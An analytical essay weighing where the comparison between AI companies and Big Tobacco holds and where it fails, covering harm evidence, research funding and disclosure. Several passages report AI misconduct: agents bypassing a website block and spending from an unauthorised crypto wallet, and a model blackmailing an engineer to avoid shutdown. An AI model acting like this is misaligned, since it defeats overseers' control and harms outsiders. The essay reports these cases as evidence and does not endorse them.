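# Where the comparison between AI companies and Big Tobacco breaks down

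## What the tobacco comparison says and how to test it

The tobacco comparison is the argument that companies building artificial intelligence (AI) resemble the large US cigarette companies that, from 1953, jointly disputed the evidence that smoking causes disease. Critics call those cigarette companies Big Tobacco. The comparison appears in academic papers, journalism and arguments over lawsuits and legislation. People now usually apply it to frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

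The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest makes one of the most forceful versions of the comparison in *We've been here before!* (2026). She argues that companies have lied many times to sell their products and that there is no reason to think the AI industry is an exception. She sees much reason to think that AI companies mislead the public "knowingly". She cites the "sound science" campaign that Philip Morris ran in the 1990s to stir up controversy over evidence that environmental toxins cause disease, and adds that cigarette companies still find ways to publish medical research. She thinks technology companies do much the same when they fund researchers and institutes, because the money creates conflicts of interest that press coverage often leaves out.

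Her history is right, but a list of industries that lied can't be used to estimate how likely the next one is to be lying, because it leaves out the honest industries. Proving that a company acted "knowingly" also requires evidence of what its executives privately believed. Research grants can show that the company has influence over scientists, but they aren't evidence of those beliefs. Outsiders did eventually get evidence of what cigarette company executives believed.

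### The cigarette companies, 1953 to 1998

In December 1953, alarmed by two studies linking smoking to lung cancer, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December, while Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* gives the 14th. The executives turned to Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the country. Its founder, John Hill, distrusted advertising because the public would see it as self-interested. He and his staff also rejected personal attacks on researchers as shortsighted. According to the historian Allan Brandt, in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, they concluded that the industry had to take control of the science, starting with a search for scientists who doubted the link to cancer. The companies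 could still compete for market share, but they had to present a united front on health.

Cigarette manufacturers and associations of tobacco growers and warehouses announced a joint research committee in January 1954 with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) reports that the advertisement ran in over 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million readers. The fourteen signatories said there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, and promised to put people's health above every other consideration in their business. PBS Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces the text.

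How much each signatory believed in 1954 is debatable, but it is harder to dispute what the industry's leaders knew in the following decade. On 17 July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote an internal memo on how a forthcoming government report might damage the industry. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* treats the memo as evidence that top executives already knew smoking was dangerous. In the government report, published in January 1964, Surgeon General Luther Terry and his ten-man committee named cigarettes as a major cause of lung cancer and chronic bronchitis. *Life* magazine declared the industry "guilty as charged", a verdict preserved in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*.

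The industry kept up its denials. In 1969 someone at Brown & Williamson drafted a proposal for putting defensive text into cigarette advertisements. It included the sentence "Doubt is our product", which critics have quoted ever since. The author reasoned that doubt was the best way to compete with the facts about smoking that the public had already absorbed. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only an educated guess at who the author was.

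Outsiders learned all this slowly. The "doubt" memo leaked from the Federal Trade Commission in 1981 (Akselrad and Proctor, *INDRA*, 2026). In May 1994 an anonymous source using the name "Mr. Butts" sent 4,000 pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who analysed them with colleagues in *The Cigarette Papers*. Lawsuits forced the companies to release far more documents. In 1998 the four largest tobacco companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 52 state and territory attorneys general. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of $200 billion to $240 billion for the payments due over the agreement's first 25 years. The agreement also dissolved three of the industry's research bodies, including the successor to the committee the companies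 had announced in 1954.

Scholars call this pattern manufactured doubt. A company publicly presents a danger as unproven, to delay regulation or lawsuits, while privately having good evidence of it. *The science of spin* defines the term more loosely, as any deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda. Under both definitions, the company must know that its public statements are misleading. A company that plays down a risk because its own staff honestly disagree about it may be reckless or wrong, but it isn't manufacturing doubt.

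### Three claims under one name

People who call AI companies the new Big Tobacco may be making any of three claims, and they often slide between them.

The *claim about the product* is that AI harms people as cigarettes do. Anyone who makes this claim should explain who is harmed, how badly, and how researchers know that AI caused the harm.

The *claim about conduct* is that AI companies influence science and politics as tobacco companies did. Most of the academic work concerns this claim. Abdalla and Abdalla identified four benefits that cigarette companies gained from funding universities: a responsible public image, influence over what universities did, influence over what individual scientists studied, and a supply of friendly academics. They then looked for the same effects from technology money. At four leading North American universities, they found 33 computer science professors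 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding sources they could establish. Nineteen of the 33, or 58%, had at some point received money directly from large technology companies. They could not establish the funding sources of another 16 such professors, and their list of 14 companies ranged from Google and OpenAI to Uber and Samsung, so the figure is a poor guide to any one frontier AI company.

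They are more cautious than Guest about what this proves. They do not claim that technology companies set out to influence academics, because litigation had exposed the cigarette companies' intentions but nothing similar had happened in technology when they wrote. They also concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They admit they chose tobacco partly for the disgust it provokes, which they hoped would make readers look harder at money from technology companies. That is a fair way to get attention, but it does not show that the two industries are alike.

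Other versions of the conduct claim concern politics more than universities. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) includes a game in which readers guess which quotations came from recent commentators on AI regulation and which from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The game is meant to show that "wait for more evidence" sounds the same whoever is speaking. But the request may be reasonable in one case and dishonest in the other, depending on what evidence the speaker already has. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) study regulatory capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. The justifications they found most often were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. A lobbyist can make all three arguments without denying any danger. The conduct claim therefore ranges from ordinary lobbying to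 the more serious charge of manufacturing doubt, and evidence of lobbying is not enough to establish that charge.

Some critics of the AI industry reject the comparison altogether. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that cigarette executives asked for more proof of a present danger, whereas AI companies do something "radically different" by flooding the debate with possible future dangers.

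The *claim about the remedy* is that governments should regulate AI, or plaintiffs should sue its makers, as they did with tobacco. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, points to Florida's suit against OpenAI and a settlement by the chatbot company Character.AI. She also cites court rulings that denied chatbots the protection of Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The remedy claim usually depends on the product and conduct claims, so a weakness in either can weaken it too. The states that settled with tobacco companies in 1998 could point to a product that made people ill and to documents about what its makers knew, and a lawyer who hopes to repeat their success needs some equivalent of each.

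A dispute over social media shows how easily an audience mixes these claims up. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said she would rather have her children smoking than alone on social media. The British politician Wes Streeting had made his own tobacco comparison the month before. Headline writers treated such remarks as rankings of harm. The British anti-smoking charity ASH objected in *Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026). According to ASH, Frederiksen wanted to draw attention to the risks children face online and to society's slow response. Streeting was comparing the tactics of technology companies with those of tobacco companies, and that comparison doesn't depend on whether social media is as deadly as cigarettes.

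ASH has a strong interest in defending tobacco's status as a uniquely lethal product, and it points out that smoking kills nearly two-thirds of long-term users. Its willingness to accept the parallel in lobbying is therefore some evidence that the parallel holds. ASH also argues that waiting for industries to regulate themselves rarely works, but it is a campaigning organisation drawing on the history of one industry, and its post doesn't discuss AI.

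### What a difference can and cannot do

The tobacco comparison is an argument from analogy. Tobacco had some feature F, and F helped bring about a result G. AI also has F, so we should expect G from AI, or at least watch for it. A *disanalogy* is a difference between the two cases that weakens this conclusion by showing that AI lacks F, or that F would not lead to G in AI's case. Most differences between the two industries do neither, so they don't affect the argument.

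Hence the test: a difference counts only against the claim that relies on the feature in which the two cases differ.

One simple difference is that people inhale cigarette smoke but not software. This rules out any argument that AI damages the body by the same route as cigarettes. It doesn't affect the conduct claim, because Hill's plan in 1953 was to find sceptical scientists, publicise them and keep the companies in line, and none of those steps depended on how the product entered the body. A software company could follow the same plan. The difference weakens part of the remedy claim, because laws against smoking indoors protect bystanders from other people's smoke and have no obvious counterpart for a chatbot. A duty to warn customers, or to pay for injuries, could still apply.

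The example is trivial, but it shows two things that matter in harder cases. First, the answer depends on exactly how someone has put the claim. If the product claim is only that AI, like cigarettes, seriously harms very large numbers of people, then inhalation is irrelevant, and a critic has to attack the size of the harm or the evidence for it. Defenders of the comparison can exploit this by retreating to a vaguer claim each time someone finds a difference, but a vaguer claim gives legislators less guidance on what to do. Second, a claim can survive a bad objection and still be false. For example, software companies could copy Hill's plan, but that isn't evidence that they have.

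### A careful use of the comparison

The California report makes a limited version of the tobacco comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. Bommasani and colleagues published the final text in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. They use tobacco as one of several historical cases, alongside the internet's early security failures and the oil companies' private climate research. They also include successes such as seat belts and building codes, so their selection is more balanced than a list of scandals.

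Their account of tobacco concentrates on information. The companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that called for more study. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for that line and fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. Weaker federal rules then overrode the states' efforts, which lawyers call preemption. Litigation eventually exposed the companies' evidence, after decades of avoidable illness and at enormous cost to the companies.

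Bommasani and colleagues infer from this that lawmakers should require AI companies to disclose what they know about the risks of their models, and that independent experts should check what the companies report. The inference holds only if the companies know things about their products that outsiders don't and have some commercial reason to keep part of it to themselves. Bommasani and colleagues assert the first premise directly, saying that frontier AI companies have the fullest information about what their models can do and what risks they carry. For the second, they rely on any company's need to earn a return.

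They write that they do not mean to suggest that AI follows "the same trajectory or incentives" as the older industries, or that frontier AI companies have the same motives as cigarette makers. As reasons for caution about the comparison, they mention that many US AI companies have acknowledged the need for transparency, and that many have published safety frameworks, which set danger thresholds and commit the company to act when a model crosses them. They say only time will tell whether the companies will keep those commitments.

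It is somewhat inconsistent to say that AI companies don't share tobacco's incentives and then base an argument on the profit motive, which cigarette companies certainly had. The most sensible reading is that the argument requires only an ordinary wish to make money, not a wish to hide a danger known to be deadly. An honest company can withhold awkward test results because its lawyers are nervous or a competitor is watching, and legislators will then know as little as if it had lied to them.

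Even if AI executives are better people than the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel, that doesn't weaken the argument for disclosure. To weaken it, a critic would have to show that outsiders can already find out what they need without the companies' help. Anyone could buy a cigarette, and independent scientists established the link with cancer by studying smokers. The tobacco companies mainly cast doubt on findings that were already public. But outsiders can study an unreleased AI model only if the company gives them access, so the case for making companies disclose is, if anything, stronger for AI than it was for tobacco.

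## Comparing the products: how certain the harm is and what good they do

In 1948 two British researchers, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, began studying lung cancer patients in London hospitals. Both men smoked. *When truth is unwelcome* (Thun, 2005) reports that they expected road tar and car exhaust to explain the rise in lung cancer better than tobacco did. In their case-control study, interviewers questioned 709 patients with lung cancer and 709 patients without cancer, matched by sex and approximate age.

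### The arithmetic of 1950

Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, counted as a smoker anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. The men divided like this:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
| Men without cancer | 622 | 27 |

Nearly every man in both rows smoked, so the percentages (99.7% and 95.8%) look unimpressive. The odds ratio shows the difference better:

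- Among men with lung cancer, the odds of being a smoker were 647 ÷ 2 = 323.5.
- Among men without cancer, they were 622 ÷ 27 ≈ 23.0.
- Dividing the first by the second gives 323.5 ÷ 23.0 ≈ 14.

Because lung cancer is rare, this odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so a man who smoked was about 14 times as likely to get the disease as a man who didn't. Doll and Hill did not calculate the ratio themselves, because statisticians had not yet worked out how to calculate and interpret odds ratios. Thun calculated it from their data, and got a ratio of nearly 7 from a large American study of the same year.

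The figure of 14 depends heavily on the only two men with lung cancer who didn't smoke. *KEY (Case-Control Studies)*, an answer sheet for a statistics exercise, gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.5 to 122.2. That range is very wide, but even at its lower end, smoking more than triples the risk.

Doll and Hill also checked whether interviewer bias could explain their results. The interviewers usually knew which patients had lung cancer, and might have exaggerated how much those patients smoked. But they had interviewed 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have the disease, and the smoking they recorded for those people matched that of the other patients without lung cancer. If the interviewers had been exaggerating, it would have been higher. Risk also rose with the amount smoked. Using assumptions they called speculative, Doll and Hill estimated it at about 6 times a non-smoker's risk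 at three cigarettes a day, 26 times at twenty and 65 times at sixty.

Nobody can calculate the risk of an AI catastrophe from observed cases, because none has happened and there are no comparable worlds that never built advanced AI. A forecaster can still offer a probability, but it has to come from an argument about how events would unfold, and a critic can reject that argument without disputing any observation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object to such estimates because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". This is a real difference from tobacco, and it weakens any comparison of the products that treats AI catastrophe as established in the way that lung cancer from smoking is.

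This problem weakens claims about harm to individual users much less. A researcher could fill in all four boxes for, say, psychiatric emergencies and chatbot use. If almost everyone used chatbots, non-users would be as scarce as non-smoking men were in 1948, but the researcher could compare heavy users with light ones, as Doll and Hill did with smokers. Cause and effect would be harder to separate than they were for smoking. Doll and Hill could rule out that cancer made people smoke, because the habit always came first. But distress may lead a lonely or suicidal person to use a chatbot, so the researcher would need to know how that person was doing beforehand.

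### Grading the harms of AI

The most useful survey of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and a team of more than 30 wrote with guidance from over 100 experts. It covers research published before December 2025. According to the report, there is now robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the case for some other risks still depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. This edition omits bias because its scope was narrowed to emerging risks, not because the evidence for bias had weakened. The entry for bias below therefore draws on *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, and the other entries draw on the report.

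| Harm | What researchers have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fake sexual images | Many documented victims; 2.2% of over 16,000 people surveyed in ten countries said someone had made such images of them | Reliable figures on frequency and severity |
| Bias | Studies showing that models still produce subtle stereotypes after training against open prejudice | Good measures of the effects outside the laboratory |
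| Cyberattacks | Evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations | An answer on whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological weapons | Tests after which several companies could not rule out that their models would help novices | Knowledge of how far practical obstacles still stop an attacker |
| Loss of control | Laboratory demonstrations of deception and of disabling oversight | Agreement on how likely it is, or on what abilities it would require |

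Even in the first row, researchers know that the harm happens but not how much of it there is, so they lack the kind of number that Doll and Hill could calculate from their data. Most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and victims of fraud are often too embarrassed to report it.

The last row has changed most since the report came out. The report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. Some experts find that implausible, and others think it could end in human extinction. The report lists three conditions for loss of control: a system must have the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them against people's wishes, and enough access to do damage. According to the report, the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities, and researchers had mostly seen the worrying behaviour in artificial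 tests.

By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own AI agents misbehaving, some involving real systems. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which an agent got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Its reasoning text included doubts about whether this was "ethical". In another case, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

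None of this is loss of control in the report's sense, because OpenAI could stop the agents and change their training. But it is evidence about two of the three conditions. Agents did use their abilities against their developer's wishes, and they had enough access to affect outsiders. The delay in finding out is also troubling, since people can't correct what they haven't noticed. Still, the count of 19 doesn't show whether such behaviour is common or becoming more so, because OpenAI chose what to publish and outsiders don't know how many agents ran over the same months.

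Courts are now considering a different kind of harm. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". A court may reject these allegations, but they are the closest AI equivalent to the claims that smokers' families brought, because they concern identifiable people, serious injuries and a product used every day.

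### Tobacco before the verdict

The contrast between tobacco's settled harm and AI's unsettled harm depends on which year of tobacco's history is used. In 1950, many doctors did not believe that smoking caused lung cancer. Thun describes how Thomas Burford, senior associate to Evarts Graham, the surgeon who co-wrote the large American study, declared that it did not while puffing on a cigarette. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* hesitated over a smaller study because its design was unfamiliar. Researchers treated the early results as provocative and set up large studies that followed people for years to see who fell ill.

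Some of the doubters were distinguished. Ronald Fisher, who had founded much of modern statistics, argued in the late 1950s that the same genes might make people both inclined to smoke and prone to cancer. He pointed to data showing that identical twins were more alike in their smoking than fraternal twins. He also emphasized an odd result that Doll and Hill had themselves reported, that patients who inhaled seemed no more likely to have lung cancer than those who didn't. Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, suspected a flaw in how researchers had chosen their subjects because the newer studies were linking smoking to so many diseases.

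Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered Fisher in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) with a short mathematical argument. If smokers get lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers and cigarettes aren't the cause, then the hidden trait that does cause it must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found a gene or habit that came close to so large a difference. Fisher's idea had been reasonable to raise, but by 1959 it was very unlikely to be right.

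AI in 2026 should therefore be compared with tobacco at a similar stage. For the chatbot cases, that is perhaps 1950, when doctors had patients and a suspected cause but still needed large follow-up studies. On that comparison, continuing disagreement among experts about AI does little to distinguish it from tobacco. The comparison still fails for catastrophic harm, because even in 1950 tobacco researchers had hundreds of sick people to count, while an AI catastrophe has not yet happened.

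### Asking for more evidence

Fisher worked as a consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, but he may well have believed what he wrote. The companies could use his doubts whether or not they shared them, which is why outsiders find it so hard to tell honest uncertainty from manufactured doubt.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, illustrates the resemblance with a guessing game about three speakers. A cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965 wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Representative Zoe Lofgren, writing with colleagues in 2024 against California's AI safety bill, complained of a "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks". The climate sceptic Fred Singer argued in 1990 that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic action.

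Although the doctor's words match Lofgren's, the two were responding to different evidence. By 1965 the Surgeon General's report, the follow-up studies and Cornfield's argument all contradicted the doctor, whereas Lofgren was writing about mass-casualty harms that nobody had observed. The game also has no controls, which would be quotations from people who called for more evidence about a scare that turned out to be false. Without them, one can't learn whether such a call is a warning sign.

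Casper and colleagues make a stronger case about regulation than about rhetoric. They separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but it isn't a reason to postpone rules that would improve understanding, such as requirements to register large models, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Without such rules, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's worried email can lose a lawsuit.

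In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, later a lead author of the California report, and sixteen co-authors argue that before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy", the risks should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They want research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it. There is a good case for this. If a novice can get the same dangerous instructions from a library, restricting the model burdens its other users and protects nobody. A premature rule can also lock in a remedy that doesn't work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises both this danger and the danger of waiting too long.

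Casper and colleagues reply that the article's milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, are too vague for anyone to know when researchers have met them. They also note that five of the seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not list, including one who was Meta's vice president of AI research. Those ties should have been disclosed and are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they don't refute it. The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues reserve their high standard for policies that are hard to reverse, and they call for incident reporting too, but don't say what regulators should do about it.

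Resisting efforts to collect evidence is a better sign of bad faith than asking for it. An honest sceptic can say what finding would change their mind, and should welcome rules that might produce it. A company that demands proof of harm while fighting incident reports is behaving suspiciously, though it may object only to the paperwork. Proving that it manufactured doubt would also require a record of what it privately believed. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, since Doll and Hill demanded a good deal of proof from themselves.

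### What good the products do

Even if AI's harms turned out to be as certain as tobacco's, a defender of the industry could say that AI has benefits to weigh against them and cigarettes have none. Abdalla and Abdalla give this defence some support by conceding that most people see technology companies as a net good. They add that it is much easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that a recommendation algorithm has hurt democracy. But their concession is about the reputation of technology companies as a whole in 2021, and they describe that reputation as already in decline.

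In *Social Media Addiction Lawsuits*, Tews (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raises several objections to the tobacco analogy. One is that social media connects friends and family, spreads news and helps people organise politically, while cigarettes do nothing comparable. She isn't writing about AI, and her argument applies to AI only as far as its benefits are real, which some researchers have tried to measure.

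The best evidence of benefit from AI comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of breast cancer screening among about 106,000 Swedish women. Compared with pairs of radiologists working without AI, radiologists working with it detected more of the cancers at screening (80.5% against 73.8%) and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. No comparable trial has shown a health benefit from cigarettes. But the trial's software was a specialised tool for reading mammograms, not a chatbot, so the result is a poor defence of frontier AI companies in particular.

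For the general-purpose models those companies sell, it's easier to measure activity than benefit. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) adds that downloads did not rise to match, which matters because a release is worth little if nobody wants it. A 30% increase in releases is still large, but measuring AI's value by the amount of code would overstate the gain several times over.

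The other half of the contrast, that tobacco has no benefit, is open to question, because smokers enjoy smoking. Economists normally count enjoyment as a benefit and measure it by how much more people would have paid for something than it cost them. In 2014, when the US Food and Drug Administration proposed extending its tobacco rules to products such as e-cigarettes and cigars, its economists cut the estimated health benefits by 70% to account for the pleasure people would lose by quitting.

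In *An evaluation of the FDA's analysis of the costs and benefits of the graphic warning label regulation* (2015), Frank Chaloupka, Kenneth Warner and other economists had already objected to the agency's use of similar reasoning, arguing that it overstated the costs of the labels and understated the benefits. Most smokers start before they are adults, become addicted and wish they could stop, so their purchases are a bad guide to what is good for them. That seems right, but it applies to more than tobacco. If an AI companion keeps a lonely teenager talking for hours, that doesn't show that the teenager benefits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a small share of companion users show increased loneliness and less social contact. A fair account would still count the mammograms as a benefit, but not this kind of use.

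AI still does far more good than cigarettes, and this matters most in deciding how to regulate it. Governments can try to reduce smoking to almost nothing and lose very little. Doing the same with AI would mean losing its help in finding extra cancers at screening, so there is a stronger case for rules that make particular uses safer than for rules meant to get people to stop using it.

A product's benefits are a much weaker answer to the conduct claim. Coal, oil and gas heated homes and powered hospitals for generations, but that did not keep the companies selling them honest. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes checked the global warming forecasts that ExxonMobil's scientists made between 1977 and 2003 in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts proved accurate, while in public the company stressed how uncertain the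 science was.

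## Comparing conduct: safety research and public warnings

ExxonMobil's scientists did good research while the company misled the public, and cigarette companies also paid for a great deal of research. An AI company therefore can't answer the conduct claim just by showing that it pays for research to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems.

### The Council for Tobacco Research

The joint committee that the companies announced in the Frank Statement took the name Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. By 1986 it claimed more than $130 million in support for independent research and nearly 2,600 resulting papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept both figures and agree that much of the work was good. The grants were also useful in court. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that had taken the council's money.

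Most of that money paid for research unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Basic research on the biology of cancer was acceptable because it did not involve tobacco. The people choosing projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals acknowledging that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They looked for research that might shift blame away from smoking, such as studies of whether keeping pet birds caused lung disease.

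Accounts differ on how much control the lawyers had. Lisa Bero writes in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that from 1966 they were directly responsible for many of the council's funding decisions. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), which she wrote with colleagues, concluded that scientific merit "played little role" in the choice of outside projects. Harmon McAllister, the council's scientific director in the 1990s, testified for the tobacco companies in a federal lawsuit that he decided which grants to fund, on the advice of a board of scientists (*Joint Defendants’ Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*). By the time he testified, he was a part-time consultant to what remained of the council.

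Both accounts may be largely true, because the council had two ways of paying for research. The scientists on the board reviewed ordinary grants, but "special projects" could bypass them. Those projects received at least $14.6 million between 1972 and 1991, about a ninth of $130 million, though the two totals cover different years. Ernest Pepples, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in a 1978 memo that their purpose was to find scientists and doctors "who might serve as industry witnesses". Honest scientists could therefore run most of the programme while lawyers used the rest to prepare for lawsuits.

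This division of labour is clearer in the spending of a later body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies founded in 1988. Over the next five years it gave $11.2 million to projects that a scientific board had reviewed, and 70% of those projects concerned pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It gave another $4.0 million to projects that tobacco executives had reviewed, and almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke.

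The companies also benefited from their scientific advisers' silence. Kenneth Warner (1991), in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, asked the 13 members of the council's board whether smoking causes lung cancer. Only four replied, all saying yes, and two more had said so in their own publications. The board had never publicly contradicted the industry's position that the link was unproven.

### Better questions than how much

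Spending and paper counts, then, can't separate honest research from the tobacco kind. Four other questions do better, and the tobacco record suggests each of them:

- **Who picks the topics?** Tobacco executives kept the sensitive ones for themselves.
- **Who can block publication?** Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970, and its executives decided which results to release. They kept back studies showing that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales.
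- **Does bad news about the company's own product come out unforced?** At Brown & Williamson, lawyers screened scientific reports to keep them out of plaintiffs' hands.
- **Can outsiders check the work?** Tobacco companies secretly supervised a Japanese study meant to undermine the evidence on second-hand smoke. An industry consultant published it alone in 1995. One of the original Japanese investigators had kept the data, and a decade later he showed that using all of it changed the conclusion.

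Frontier AI companies compare best with the tobacco industry in their choice of research topics. In November 2025 Anthropic had about 60 research teams looking for threats, building safeguards or studying AI's economic effects, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Citing the number of teams is the same sort of boast as the Council for Tobacco Research's count of its papers. But one of Anthropic's teams tests whether each new version of its AI model, Claude, could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, while the council mostly avoided research on its sponsors' product. Still, AI companies decide what to study, and critics object to what they leave out. Geoff Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction playbook*, complains that technology companies set up university centres on ethics but never on governance.

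AI companies do worse on publication, because a company can usually stop its own employees from publishing. In 2020 Reuters obtained internal documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff about sensitive subjects. That year Google was advertising more than 200 papers on responsible AI. This is uncomfortably close to tobacco practice, although it concerns one company six years ago, and asking for a positive tone is less serious than suppressing a result. The safety researcher Mrinank Sharma made a vaguer complaint when he left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that its staff faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes his letter, which is evidence about the company's priorities but not of a suppressed paper.

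AI companies have voluntarily published far more bad news about their products than tobacco companies did. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that someone was about to shut the model down, and that the only employee who could prevent this was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him. Anthropic published this result and also reported that a model had complied with requests for help planning a terrorist attack. The 19 incidents that OpenAI published in 2026 are stronger evidence of this difference, since some of them involved real systems. Outsiders learned comparable things about cigarettes from leaks and lawsuits.

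Some of these disclosures should be discounted because they did little damage to the company that made them. Anthropic said that nearly all the popular models it tested from other companies also resorted to blackmail, and that Claude had stopped after changes. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further when Anthropic revealed that hackers had used Claude. He accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate freely downloadable models out of existence. Meta released such models, so he had an interest too, but he was right that a company can benefit from disclosing a danger. A cigarette company had nothing to gain by announcing that its product caused cancer, whereas an AI company that announces a danger may also be advertising its model's power or burdening its competitors. Voluntary disclosure is therefore weaker evidence of honesty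 in AI than it would have been in tobacco.

Outsiders can check some of the work by testing released models, as Anthropic did with its competitors' models, but they can't test unreleased ones. When CBS News reported on Anthropic in November 2025, Congress had not required commercial developers to test for safety. Britain has a government institute that tests models, but Mulgan says the first warnings about Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models came from Amazon.

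### What the survey of professors found

Abdalla and Abdalla surveyed all tenure-track computer science researchers at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, not only those who had published on AI ethics. They searched each researcher's website and CV for grants or awards from large technology companies. The last column below shows the lowest and highest possible share of professors who had received such money, assuming that either none or all of the professors whose funding was unknown had received it.

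| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

The ranges are wide because so many professors published too little about their funding. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted doctoral funding and past employment, including internships, the share rose to 84% of all professors with known records and 97% of those who had published on AI ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that an old internship is a weak reason to suspect anyone's conclusions.

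Professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have company money than other AI professors (58% in both groups), so there is no sign in the survey that companies were singling out potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla had warned that the companies' general interest in AI might explain the pattern. Their argument doesn't depend on deliberate targeting, because they think professors who rely on company grants will drift towards questions the companies like, whatever anyone intends.

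That is plausible, but the survey recorded who received money and not what they went on to write. Bero and a colleague measured both for tobacco. They examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke and found that the only factor that predicted a conclusion of "not harmful" was whether the author had ties to the tobacco industry; the quality of the review made no difference. A similar study of papers on AI risk would tell us much more than another count of grants. The survey also covered ethics papers only up to April 2020, before Anthropic existed, and couldn't capture research that companies do themselves.

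### Denying a danger and announcing one

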